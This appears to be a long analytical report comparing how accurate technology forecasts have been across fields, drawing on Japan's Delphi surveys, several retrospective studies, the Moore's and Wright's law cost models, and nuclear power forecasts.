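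Yokoo concludes that life science is open to breakthroughs, which a Delphi survey is bad at predicting because a median hides the views of a far-sighted minority. For example, experts filled in the sixth survey just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. They expected cloning from the body cells of livestock to be in practical use in 2015. Practical use comes later than a first success, but few of the experts can have known how close the first success was.

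Much of the apparent earliness may come from how the topics were graded, though. All thirteen of the very early topics were only partly realised. They include explaining the link between thought and the activity of neurons, explaining the biological basis of human emotion, and using an explanation of ageing to develop a therapy against it. Scientists had made progress on all three by 2009 but had hardly settled any of them. Such topics can count as partly realised almost as soon as research begins to produce results.

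Of the 46 life-science topics that were not yet due, 63% had been at least partly realised, close to the 68% for the whole survey. Either the life scientists predicted dates that were far too late, or whether a topic in this field was counted as partly realised depended little on how much time had passed.

### A cancer treatment that stays sixteen years away

The forecasts for preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, were instead too early. In 1977 experts expected a practical method by 1993. The next three surveys included the topic in two fields, so each produced two dates: 1999 and 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In 1997 both groups of experts said 2013, so the expected wait was sixteen years, the same as in 1977. The ninth survey, in 2010, had a narrower topic about a drug, which experts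 expected to exist by 2023 and to be in general clinical use by 2032.

The 1992 topic required effective measures in practical use, so panels had less room to give partial credit than for a topic about explaining emotion, and they graded it as unrealised. Medical forecasts can therefore look too pessimistic on topics about understanding the body and too optimistic on topics about treating patients.

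Expected dates are commonly and repeatedly postponed in every field. NISTEP compared 382 topics that appeared in both the 1992 and 1997 surveys. The expected date was at least three years later for 342 of them and at least three years earlier for only two, one of which was gene therapy for genetic disorders. The average date became 6.3 years later in the five years between the surveys, so the typical topic was slightly further away in 1997 than in 1992.

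| Field | Repeated topics | Average delay between the 1992 and 1997 surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 15 | 3.9 years |
| Communication | 19 | 4.6 years |
| Health | 35 | 4.9 years |
| Transport | 21 | 5.1 years |
| Life science | 24 | 5.6 years |
| Resources and energy | 49 | 7.4 years |
| Electronics | 7 | 8.7 years |

A delay of less than five years means that a topic came closer. As in the grades, information did best by this measure and energy did badly, but transport was close to health, and electronics was the second worst of the fourteen fields. The comparison leaves out topics dropped after 1992, including any that had already succeeded, so it describes the topics still unrealized in each field better than the field's whole record.

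### Could some panels have been stricter than others?

The main weakness of the ranking is that different panels graded different fields. If the medical panel was reluctant to call anything finished and the computing panel was not, their scores would differ even if the forecasts were equally good. For the grading published in 2010, twelve panels of about ten members each divided up the topics and agreed on the grades by discussion. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010), each panel had one meeting for this, in January 2010, where it also had to discuss interim results from the new survey. If the panels covered all 4,320 topics, each had about 360 on average. Members may have prepared their grades beforehand, but there can't have been much time to compare standards.

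Experts from different fields disagreed about when the same technology would come into use. In the 1997 survey, marine scientists expected electricity from hot underground rock to be in widespread use by 2011, while resources and energy experts did not expect even practical use until 2021. Experts who disagree that much might also disagree about whether a technology has already come into use.

In 1989, panels graded 28% of the first survey's topics as fully realised, but in 1996 the figure was 26%. Technologies don't normally disappear, so the later grading should have found at least as many successes. The later panels may have been stricter, or the percentage may have fallen because more of the difficult, late-dated topics had become due.

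Information's lead over medicine could well come from differences in how strictly the panels graded. Among topics in the second survey that had at least partly happened, the panels graded 65% as fully realised in information but only 21% in health. Yet only 17% of all health topics failed completely, compared with 36% in information. Whether information was forecast better than medicine therefore depends almost entirely on where the panels drew the line between full and partial realisation.

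Transport and energy are different because most of their topics got no credit. To match information's lenient rate in the second survey, transport would have needed about five more successes among its 12 unrealised topics, and energy eight or nine among its 16. Some of the energy verdicts are questionable. For example, the panel graded practical coal liquefaction as unrealised because of its cost, although the South African company Sasol had been making motor fuel from coal commercially since the 1950s. But closing the gap would require reversing about half of the energy failures.

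## Could the gap between fields come from how forecasts are chosen and scored?

Part of the gap could come from how forecasts are chosen and scored. A field looks easy to forecast if its forecasters make safe predictions, look only a few years ahead, or use wording so vague that almost any outcome would fit. Sceptics can also point to a study of several hundred forecasts in which technology area made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, although computing forecasts did better than others there too. None of the main studies directly measured how bold each forecast was.

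### Studies that found little or no difference

Using their 30% time window, Fye and colleagues found that about 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the time horizon and the forecasting method significantly affected accuracy. According to the website New Space Economy, the other seven included the technology area, the type of prediction, and the maturity and complexity of the technology.

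If technology area had no influence, the gaps in Albright's list and in Kott and Perconti's list might be quirks of those lists. But Fye and colleagues also report that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, and that they could not explain why from their data. Both findings can be true, because a single test across every area can easily miss a difference if two areas stand out slightly and the others are much alike.

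The paper came out of a project for the US Defense Department, in which the Tauri Group, a consultancy, verified 310 forecasts. In 2012 the company extended the work, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. It judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. New Space Economy reports that forecasts about computers and autonomous systems were more accurate than others among the original 310, then repeats this as a finding of the research in general. It gives no success rate for any area, so it is unclear whether the larger collection showed the same pattern.

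A third collection does have success rates by subject, but the subjects are very broad. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time (47 of 128) and energy forecasts 31% (10 of 32). Only economic forecasts did clearly worse, at 19% (17 of 91). The samples are so small that the true success rate could be more than 20 percentage points higher for technology than for energy, or higher for energy by a smaller margin. The technology category also combines computers with aircraft and spacecraft, so its rate can't be used to judge computing forecasts alone.

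In one of the source documents, a 1975 NASA volume on the "management of information" in space, 19 of the 28 forecasts succeeded (68%). If all 28 belong to the technology category, as seems likely, only 28% of the other 100 technology forecasts succeeded. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the volume's forecasts were extrapolated from numerical trends, and the other two documents that relied on this method were about population and agriculture. The high success rate could therefore come from the method as easily as from the subject. Another NASA report from the same period, which covered some of the same subjects with less numerical methods, had a success rate of 41%.

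### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

An older study by Wise found large differences between some fields, but they don't separate computing from the rest. Fewer than half of the American predictions it examined from 1890 to 1940 had come true or were on the way to coming true. O'Reilly's *12.4 Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on technology management, reports results for Wise's 18 technology areas. Housing was the worst, with 18% of 22 forecasts right, and new materials was the best, with 78% of 18. The median area had 45% right, and the middle half of the areas lay between 38% and 51%.

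Much of that spread could be luck. Suppose every area had a true success rate of 45% and about 20 forecasts, roughly as many as housing and new materials had. Chance alone would then put the middle half of the areas between about 37% and 53%, which is almost exactly what Wise found. If most areas had many more forecasts than that, luck would explain less of the spread. The scores for housing and new materials are harder to explain by chance, because chance would seldom produce two such extreme results among 18 areas.

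Forecasts about new materials, a physical field, also did well in Japan's first survey, which counts against any simple rule that physical technologies are hard to forecast. Wise's study provides little evidence about computing's lead, however, because electronic computers barely existed before 1940.

Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. If the same was true later, better-informed forecasters are unlikely to be the reason computing forecasts were more accurate.

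### Why a test can miss a real gap

Suppose that forecasts in one field have an 80% chance of coming true and those in another have a 50% chance, and that a researcher checks 20 of each. On average, 16 will come true in the first field and 10 in the second. But the counts will often be closer by chance, such as 15 and 11, which is not a statistically significant difference. A chi-squared test, a common way to compare two hit rates, would detect the gap only about half the time. Fisher's exact test, the more cautious method that Mullins used, would detect it about 40% of the time. The researcher would need about 40 forecasts in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

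A strict time window makes the gap harder to detect. If only half of the events that eventually happen do so within the window, the two hit rates drop to 40% and 25%. The researcher would then need about 150 forecasts in each field, so a collection of 310 would be just enough to compare two fields, and Fye and colleagues had to divide theirs among more than two.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether any of seven forecasting methods did worse. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, but the test included only 58 of them, so the shortfall was not statistically significant. This means the experts may have been no worse than guessing, but it doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that all seven methods beat guessing.

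### Safe forecasts and bold ones

Differences in the mix of forecasts could produce a large gap between two fields even if both were equally predictable. Suppose every forecast predicts either a modest extension of existing technology or a leap to something new, and that in both fields 90% of the modest extensions and 25% of the leaps come true.

| Field | Modest extensions | Leaps | Expected hits | Hit rate |
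|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 4 | 14.4 + 1.0 = 15.4 | 77% |
| Second | 4 | 16 | 3.6 + 4.0 = 7.6 | 38% |

These rates are close to those for computing and for everything else on Albright's list. But the mixes of extensions and leaps have to be very lopsided to produce a gap this wide. If the first field had 12 extensions and 8 leaps, and the second had 8 and 12, the hit rates would be 64% and 51%. Different mixes could easily explain a gap of ten or fifteen points, but it is hard to explain all of Albright's gap this way.

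Forecasts within a single field can differ greatly in difficulty. In 1975 NASA's forecasters predicted that the space programme would return more data to Earth by 2000 than it had in 1974, which was almost bound to come true. They also predicted that by 2000 at least one satellite would return ten trillion bits of images a day. The Terra satellite, launched in 1999, returned about a sixth of that, and Mullins's team found in 2018 that no satellite had reached the target. The same target appears in two separate forecasts in the collection, so one mistaken expectation counted as two failures.

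Evidence that bold forecasts fail more often is limited. Wise found that predictions of no change were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Fye and colleagues found that a technology's maturity and complexity, which are rough guides to how hard it is to forecast, had no significant effect on accuracy. O'Hanlon's military predictions fit the idea much better, since nearly all his predictions of moderate progress were right and all his predictions of high progress were wrong. None of these comparisons quite measures boldness, though, because a prediction of no change can be very bold in a field that is moving quickly.

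### Differences in horizon and method

Differences in horizon alone could create a gap between fields in a collection that mixes short-range and long-range forecasts. Suppose 80% of the forecasts in one field look no more than ten years ahead, but only 20% do in another. At the success rates that Fye and colleagues found, about 34% of the forecasts in the first field would succeed, compared with about 19% in the second. This effect doesn't apply to Albright's list or to Kott and Perconti's, where the horizons hardly varied.

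Mullins found no such effect among long-range forecasts. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 37% for those more than twenty years ahead. The scoring rule may obscure a decline, because the window in which a forecast counts as correct widens with the horizon. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Muehlhauser finds this model of guessing unconvincing, but the wider window makes distant forecasts easier to hit under any model.

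The choice of documents seems to matter at least as much. Fye and colleagues found that 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, while Mullins, using the same 30% rule, found that 37% of those looking ten years or more ahead did. This 23-point gap is as large as the one Kott and Perconti found between informational and physical technologies.

Forecasts about computing could also do better because of their method, if the field has better numerical records and so attracts more forecasts based on trends. In Mullins's collection, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the comparison partly reflects the quality of that report.

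Method doesn't always explain a difference between subjects, either. Only 19% of economic forecasts succeeded, and Mullins suggests this may be because 53% of them came from scenarios or games, which had a fairly low success rate. Another 37% came from models and 10% from numerical trends. But if the economic forecasts had matched the average success rate for each method, about 35% of them would have succeeded, roughly the same as in the whole collection. Economic forecasts therefore seem to have been worse, or at least harder, than others made in the same way.

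### Wording, checking and grading

Vague wording usually helps a forecast, because a lenient judge can find some reading that came true, but it can also hurt a forecast that is scored on its date. A 1964 forecast in Mullins's collection was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood forecasts like this one. Another 1964 forecast, about air transport, was also for 1984. The researchers dated the event to 1942 and counted the forecast as a failure because the event came 42 years early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates, so vagueness may not push scores consistently in one direction.

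The way a study treats hedged forecasts can change which forecasts it scores. Mullins excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen, but treated "likely" and "should" as plain predictions. If experts in one field hedge their boldest forecasts, this rule removes those and leaves the safer ones. Kott and Perconti graded "may" and "could" statements as plain predictions, so a failed forecast worded that way would count against its field in their study but be left out of Mullins's.

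Researchers also can't check every forecast. The Tauri Group verified about half of the assessable forecasts in its 2012 collection, and Mullins verified 57% of those in the later one. If failures are harder to confirm in one field than in another, measured accuracy can differ even when the forecasts are equally good. Suppose two fields each have 100 forecasts, of which 50 come true. In the first, researchers can confirm 40 successes but only 20 failures, perhaps because abandoned projects leave few records, so the measured hit rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. In the second, they confirm 25 of each, so the measured hit rate is 50%, which is 17 points lower.

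The gap between fields could also come from how strictly forecasts are graded. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, much of whose work is about computing, judged 78% of his own predictions entirely correct. Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, put his accuracy at 7%. The two may not have graded exactly the same predictions, but even a much smaller difference in strictness between the panels grading two fields, as may have happened in Japan, could produce a false gap.

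### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair comparison would use precisely worded forecasts with the same time horizons and methods in every field. The same people would grade a random sample from each field, rather than whichever forecasts were easiest to verify. The forecasts would also have to be equally difficult, which is much harder to arrange.

| Study | Same horizon across fields? | Same forecasting method? | Same judges? | Difficulty measured? |
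|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kott and Perconti | Nearly | Mostly expert judgement | Partly, since assessors graded only what they knew | No |
| Japan's surveys | No | Yes | No, each field had its own panel | No |
| Fye and colleagues | No, but they tested its effect | No, but they tested its effect | One research team | Only roughly, through maturity and complexity |

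Albright's study comes closest on everything except difficulty, but it has only a hundred forecasts, many of them vague. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for a study that avoided these problems and covered a large, varied set of long-range forecasts, but he found none.

Muehlhauser suggests two ways to measure how difficult a forecast is. One is to take a poll when the forecast is made, which is no longer possible for Kahn and Wiener's list. The other is to extend the existing trend in a straight line and see whether the forecasters did better. Researchers can still do this for old forecasts where the records survive.

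The second method might remove computing's lead altogether, but the lead could still be real. A thousandfold increase in computer power is a large change, but predicting it only extends the existing trend if computers have been improving at that rate for years. If computing forecasters made safer predictions only because steady trends had made large changes safe to predict, their field really was easier to forecast.

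## Do steady cost and performance trends make a field easier to forecast?

A fast, steady trend makes it easier to forecast when a product will become affordable, but not what it will cost in a particular year. Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list to such trends, which were already visible in 1967. Albright also suggested that the trends might last because cheaper components let more people afford to experiment with them, and what those people learn makes the components cheaper still.

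Tests on dozens of technologies support one part of this explanation, that a trend like computing's is unusually useful to a forecaster. There is much less evidence that anyone in 1967 could have known which trends would last.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. Ten years later he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. A cost that falls by 10% a year halves about every 6.6 years, regardless of how much of the product manufacturers make.

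Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total number ever built doubled. With a learning rate of 20%, an aeroplane that costs $100,000 when a factory has built 1,000 will cost $80,000 at 2,000 and $64,000 at 4,000. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Our World in Data points out that making more of almost anything lowers its price at first, but under Wright's law every further doubling lowers it by the same percentage.

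The difference between the two laws matters for policy, because a government can speed up progress by buying more only if costs fall through production rather than simply with time. For forecasting, though, the laws often give the same results. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, each doubling takes the same number of years, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year.

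*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, while cumulative production doubled about every 14 months. This is equivalent to a fall of about 45% per doubling, so a law based on time and a law based on cumulative production both describe the decline.

### Which law forecasts better?

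Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on the costs of 62 technologies, most of them in chemicals, energy and computer hardware. The records covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers used hindcasting, in which they fitted each law to a technology's data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

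Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that attributes falling costs purely to economies of scale, and so predicts them from an industry's current annual output alone, was slightly less accurate over short horizons. Another law, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

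Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The best forecasts were for products outside computing, such as beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium. The costs of these products changed so slowly that almost any method would have come close, so they are weak evidence against Albright's explanation. Nagy and colleagues also found that computer hardware improved along the same kind of curve as other technologies, only faster.

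Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using actual figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts. Real forecasters would not have these figures. Even with this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, because cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it adds little to a forecast based on time alone. Moore's law is therefore good enough for comparing fields, and it is easier to use.

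### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, 43 of them chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included all four hardware technologies but only four of the ten energy technologies. Crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity were among those excluded. The data are therefore consistent with falling costs being more common in computing than in energy, but they are of little help with transport or medicine because they include only one series about cars and one about gene sequencing.

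In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Using logarithms turns a constant percentage change into a constant step. The model is a random walk, so the shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 20% one year, the forecast is for the usual decline to resume from the new, higher level, not for the cost to return to its old path.

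To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond took the average change over the past *m* years and extended it for *h* years, the horizon. The forecast can go wrong because of shocks that have not happened yet, whose variances add up to *h*K². It can also go wrong because *m* past changes give only a rough estimate of the drift. The variance of that estimate is K²/*m*, and an error in the yearly change grows *h* times larger over *h* years, which multiplies its variance by *h*². Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the typical error in the logarithm of the cost:

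K × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

A 20-year forecast based on five years of data has an expected error of 10K, and four fifths of the error's variance comes from misjudging the drift. With 20 years of data, the expected error drops to 6.3K.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts, each made from only five yearly changes, with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, which makes a typical error about 1.4 times the predicted size. This is probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to push costs in the same direction.

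Trends were also fairly durable. Farmer and Lafond found occasional breaks, but judged them too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Forecasts improved with longer records, which suggests that old data stayed relevant. This pattern held with up to 35 years of data, though only five technologies had records that long. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, but they found no significant bias in either direction at horizons of up to 11 years.

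Costs that fell faster were also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly fall in log cost, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. Because of it, the future cost of a computer chip is harder to predict than that of a chemical.

### Why a fast trend helps with dates

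Forecasts like those on Kahn and Wiener's list give a date, however, and a given error in cost causes a smaller error in the date when the trend is fast. Suppose a forecaster expects a component to cost $1 in 2020, but it still costs $1.50. If the cost is falling by 30% a year, it will reach $1 in just over a year. If it is falling by 3% a year, that will take about 13 years. The error in the date is roughly the error in the logarithm of the cost divided by the drift.

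The table below applies this to two hypothetical technologies, each forecast 20 years ahead from 20 years of past data. Drift is negative when costs fall, but the table omits the minus signs.

| | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.35 (cost falls about 30% a year) | 0.03 (cost falls about 3% a year) |
| Volatility | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Typical error in log cost | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Typical error in cost | A factor of 2.6 | A factor of 1.5 |
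| Typical error in date | 2.7 years | Nearly 13 years |

The forecaster predicts the cost of the slow technology more accurately than that of the fast one, but the error in the date is nearly five times as large. The figure of 13 years is very rough, because more shocks will change the cost during that time. If the forecaster has overestimated the already small drift, the cost may not reach the target for many decades.

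These invented numbers make fast trends look easier to forecast than they are, because real technologies that improve quickly tend to be more volatile. The next table shows the same calculation with drifts and volatilities that Lafond and colleagues measured.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 0.593 | 0.314 | A factor of 7.3 | 3.3 years |
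| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.240 | A factor of 4.6 | 3.0 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.383 | A factor of 11 | 5.4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.153 | A factor of 2.6 | 8.0 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.049 | 0.022 | A factor of 1.1 | 2.8 years |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.047 | A factor of 1.3 | 7.8 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.080 | A factor of 1.7 | 23 years |

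Date forecasts are relatively accurate for computing technologies, even though their costs are the hardest to predict. They are just as accurate for geothermal electricity, because its cost fell slowly but very steadily. The date error depends on the ratio of volatility to drift, so a slow trend can be as useful as a fast one if it is steady enough. On the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted, a technology with a drift of 0.5 would typically have a date error of about five years, and one with a drift of 0.03 about nine. A fast trend therefore roughly halves the date error, which is too small an advantage to explain by itself why computing's hit rate was twice that of other fields.

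Fast trends also make the date of an event less sensitive to mistakes about the cost it requires, which may matter more. Few of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list named a cost. Most were about uses, so the forecasters had to guess, at least implicitly, how cheap a technology would have to become before people used it in that way. If it has to become ten times cheaper than they guessed, the event comes less than seven years late with a drift of 0.35, but 77 years late with a drift of 0.03. Higher volatility does not reduce this advantage. Forecasters of computing could be badly wrong about what a home computer would have to cost and still be right that people would own one by 2000.

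This works only where cost is the main obstacle. A fall in the price of components does little for a forecast of human hibernation.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1967

Kahn and Wiener were forecasting 33 years ahead, and Moore had published his article two years earlier, with about six years of data on chips. The formula gives an error of 14.6K for six years of data and a 33-year horizon. With the drift and volatility later measured for transistors, a cost forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of more than 30, but a forecast of the date when costs reached a given level would be wrong by only about seven years, or nearer ten after allowing for shocks that push in the same direction. Even a short record could therefore have supported a forecast that cheap electronics would arrive well before 2000. For primary aluminium, the date error would be more than 50 years.

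This calculation is weak because it uses a drift and a volatility that nobody could have measured in 1967. Other fields had trends too. Kay argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in new materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and that Kahn and Wiener's institute did this. Such a forecaster would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay offered no measurements, so this is a broad impression. If it is right, forecasters had visible trends in several fields, and computing stood out because its trend continued.

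The 2000 deadline also made these errors unequal, because a technology still counted as a hit if it came early but not if it came late. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, which fits Kay's claim that electronics improved faster than its trend. Extending the 1967 trend in a straight line would have been a mistake, but it would have lowered computing forecasters' scores very little when judges checked the list in 2000.

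Hindsight affects the statistical tests as well. Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record, but a forecaster near the start of a record could not have known which technologies would qualify. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database, which largely overlaps with Farmer and Lafond's, comes from cost curves published in the research literature and is not a representative sample. Researchers have less reason to publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Trend forecasts are therefore probably less reliable across all technologies than in these tests.

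### Trends that failed inside computing

One trend in computing can stop while others continue. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose for decades as transistors shrank. The chip industry and its suppliers planned around a shared document, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Its 2001 edition projected clock speeds of about 6.7 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016.

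Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the company then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Desktop processors still ran below 4 gigahertz in 2010, and at about 4 to 5 gigahertz in 2016. The projection was too high by a factor of about three after nine years and about six after fifteen.

Clock speeds stopped following their earlier trend because of heat. Engineers had been able to lower the voltage each time transistors shrank, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. By the mid-2000s, current was leaking through the tiny transistors, which made it hard to lower the voltage any further. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors per chip kept rising. In 2001, transistor counts and clock speeds had both been rising for decades on the same chips, but a forecaster who extended both trends would have been right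 only about transistor counts. The chip industry made the mistake about clock speed even though it knew the technology better than anyone and was using the forecast to set its own targets.

Forecasters can't tell from even an accurate cost curve what people will do with a cheaper machine. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, gives the example of Ken Olsen, a pioneer of minicomputers at DEC, who doubted that people needed computers at home. Olsen later said he meant computers that would run the house, so the remark may not be the blunder it seems. The spreadsheet is a clearer example. It arrived on personal computers in 1979 and soon gave many businesses a reason to buy one, but no one could have predicted it from the falling price of memory.

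Broadly worded forecasts avoid this problem. One of the best-rated items on the 1967 list, "pervasive business use of computers", comes true if businesses find any important uses. A forecaster could get it right from the cost trend alone, without foreseeing any particular use. Computing's steady trends may therefore have helped most with forecasts that were vague about use, which also benefit most from a lenient judge.

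Researchers disagree about how far forecasters should rely on trends. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of predictions in *MIT Technology Review*, found that they had a poor record and suggested that forecasters would do better to monitor components, such as chips, that improve rapidly for decades. Luu, by contrast, found that futurists who applied one big idea to every question, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, generally did badly even when the idea was correct. The two findings are compatible, because a forecaster can know how quickly chips are improving and still know very little about the banks or hospitals that will use them.

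### Newer tests, and the spread of technologies

*The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, divides a technology's growth into a formative phase, an accelerating phase and a phase of steady growth. When technologies moved from accelerating to steady growth, the learning rate (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production) rose in 10 of 17 cases, but the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 6 of 19. Production takes longer to double once growth slows, so costs can fall more with each doubling and still fall more slowly each year. Forecasts that assume a constant yearly percentage fall in cost, as Moore's law does, would then be too optimistic about mature technologies.

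The evidence for a slowdown is suggestive at best. If each record were equally likely to speed up or slow down, 6 or fewer of the 19 would speed up about one time in twelve. Seventeen of the records are national or regional, and several may describe the same technology in different countries. In both global records, the yearly fall in cost sped up.

Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* that Wright's law alone may instead underestimate how quickly a new technology will get cheaper. They found they could explain power plant costs better by separating the benefits of building larger units from the benefits of experience.

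An adoption forecast has to predict how widely people will use a technology as well as what it will cost. Forecasters often predict use with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, lists the S-curve, the exponential curve of Moore's law and the experience curve of Wright's law as the three main types of curve.

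*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested S-curves on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had remarkably similar shapes. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 20 million users could mean anywhere from 10 million to 40 million, but it is far more accurate than most long-range forecasts of new technology.

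All 120 technologies had already matured, so the test leaves out any that reached a small market and then disappeared. Early in a technology's growth, a forecaster also has to estimate the level at which it will stop growing. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are regularities in past data and that using them carelessly can make a contested political process look inevitable.

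If canals and mobile phones do spread along similar curves, transport may not be much harder to forecast than communications once a technology has taken off. Accuracy would then differ between fields mostly for technologies that had not yet started to spread. In 1967, forecasters could extend a curve for business computers, but they had no curve for hibernation or mining with nuclear explosives.

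## Why have energy forecasts missed in both directions?

Official forecasters expected far too much of nuclear power and far too little of solar power. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the world would most likely have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, which was ten times the actual figure. Forty years later, energy modellers projected that the cost of solar power would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but it fell by 15% a year.

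### Nuclear power

World nuclear capacity grew from 7 gigawatts (GW) in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975, or 29% a year. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* sets out the forecasts that the IAEA and the US Atomic Energy Commission made near the end of this boom.

| Year | IAEA's "most likely" forecast, 1974 | US Atomic Energy Commission's range, 1974 | Actual capacity |
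|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 GW | 198–269 GW | About 135 GW |
| 1985 | 663 GW | 521–695 GW | Just under 250 GW |
| 2000 | 3,600 GW | 2,450–3,950 GW | About 350 GW |

The nuclear capacity that the IAEA forecast for 1980 arrived about five years late, judging by the 1985 figure in the IAEA Bulletin (2009). Even the lowest American forecast for 2000 was seven times too high.

The IAEA's forecast implied that nuclear capacity would grow by about 16% a year, well below the earlier rate of 29%. At 29%, capacity would have passed 50,000 GW by 2000. It actually grew by between 5 and 6% a year. Oil had just quadrupled in price, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that fuel for a reactor would cost no more than a quarter as much as fuel oil for the same electricity. They also listed most of what later went wrong, including construction delays, financing, regulation and public opposition, but still expected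 nuclear plants to make up nearly 40% of the world's generating capacity by 2000.

Much of the error was in forecasts of demand. Before the oil crisis, forecasters assumed that electricity use in industrial countries would grow by 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century, a sixfold increase in 25 years. In 1973 an official French report forecast that France would need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, according to Global Chance, a French association of energy analysts. Actual demand was about 430 terawatt-hours. Later reports in the same series projected 158 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but France had about 63 GW.

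French capacity would have been about 90 GW if it had fallen short only in proportion to demand. Weak demand may therefore explain more than half of the shortfall, although the later reports may have used a lower demand forecast. Engineering explains some of the rest. About 40 GW of the projected capacity was to come from fast breeder reactors like Superphénix, which can produce more fuel than they use. France built only one Superphénix and closed it in 1998.

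Nuclear forecasts have been too low as well as too high. Goodman and Krymm list American forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 GW in those made in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest, and it was too low. Projections for 2000 by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, were also too low, even those made as late as 1999. NEI Magazine puts this down to pessimism after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the problem of nuclear waste. Forecasters had not foreseen that operators would keep old plants running for longer and shut them down less often for maintenance.

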